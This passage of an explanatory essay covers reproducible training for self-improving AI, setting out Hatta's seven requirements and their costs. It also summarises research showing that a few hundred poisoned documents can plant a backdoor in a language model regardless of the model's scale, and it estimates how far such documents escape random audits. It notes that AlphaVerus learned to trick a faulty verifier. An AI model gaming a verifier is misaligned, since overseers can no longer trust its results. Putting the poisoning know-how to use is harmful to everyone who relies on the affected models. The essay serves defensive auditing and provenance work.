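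Hatta's case for repeatable training starts from copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code on the same terms, so that users can rebuild it. A model's weights have no such source, so Hatta wants exact rebuilding to give the assurance that source code gives for ordinary programs. He sets out seven requirements, with future self-improving systems in mind.

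| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| R1: complete list of inputs | The exact data, code and settings, the initial weights or seed, the optimizer state at each checkpoint, and the software and hardware |
| R2: deterministic training | The same inputs give the same bits, or the developer declares a tolerance and a statistical test |
| R3: known tools and hardware | The developer specifies the hardware or supplies software that removes the differences |
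| R4: outside confirmation | Independent organisations retrain or rerun models and publish hashes |
| R5: log of self-improvement | A signed log records each checkpoint, and all training code and data that the system produced for itself |
| R6: lasting verifiability | After the system changes its own training code, the new code must also be repeatable and open to audit |
| R7: affordable cost | The demands must be realistic for the size of the model |

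R1 goes further than the 2024 Open Source AI Definition, which requires enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Such a system would have different weights, so nobody could use it to check the original by comparing hashes. Hatta considers R6 an open research problem that no existing design has been shown to solve.

The tolerance that R2 permits would weaken the scheme, because dishonest trainers can exploit it, as they did with proof-of-learning. The other weak point is cost, and Hatta concedes that most organisations cannot meaningfully be asked to make a trillion-parameter model fully reproducible at 2026 prices. He would begin with small, specialised models and let outsiders rebuild only parts of larger runs, but checking a sample of training steps can easily miss a single altered step.

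He also considers the objection that only large companies could afford to comply, which would strengthen their position. In response, he proposes adjusting the requirements to the size of the model and having a neutral consortium run the checks. This might spread the cost fairly, but a company would still have to give the consortium its data and weights.

### What provenance adds

A verified history can rule out undeclared data and undeclared changes to the recipe, but the declared data may still be harmful, and a very small amount may be enough to plant a back door. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, adding documents designed to plant a back door. They found that the number of such documents needed stays almost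 constant as models and datasets grow, and that a few hundred can be enough. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data.

Suppose an attacker adds 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Their tokens would make up one in 20,000 of the smallest dataset and about one in 870,000 of the largest. If the attacker hid them among OPEN-1B's 332 million documents, an auditor would have to read about 3.3 million documents chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At one minute per document, this would take about 55,000 hours, and the auditor would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

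A complete record is more useful once somebody knows what to look for. If researchers find a back door that responds to a particular phrase, they can search the training data for that phrase and identify the documents that caused the back door. They can also find other models trained on the same documents. If the developer has no reliable record, the researchers have to test each suspect model separately.

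### Repeatable and still harmful

A training run can be repeatable and still produce a harmful model, even without an attacker. If a model learns during training to trick a faulty verifier, as AlphaVerus did, an exact repeat will produce a model that tricks it in the same way. A developer could also publish the recipe for a harmful model, and anyone who repeated the run could confirm that it produces that model.

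Whether a repeatable run or a proof is more useful depends on what the buyer wants to know. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two image classifiers. Auditors have replayed every training step of the first, but nobody has verified its behaviour. The second comes from an unrepeatable run, but a sound verifier that accounts for rounding has certified most of its test images on the hospital's type of hardware. The second therefore comes with better evidence about whether slight noise in those images could change the diagnosis. But only the first has a training history the hospital can check to find out whether the supplier used patients' scans without permission.

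Hatta argues that safety-critical medicine, defence and government procurement should require at least R1 to R4 for self-improving systems. A hospital that bought a language model under these rules would know which documents had gone into it. The hospital would still have to test whether the model gives safe advice, using the delivered weights on the machines that serve its doctors, and repeat the tests after each change to the model or the software that runs it.
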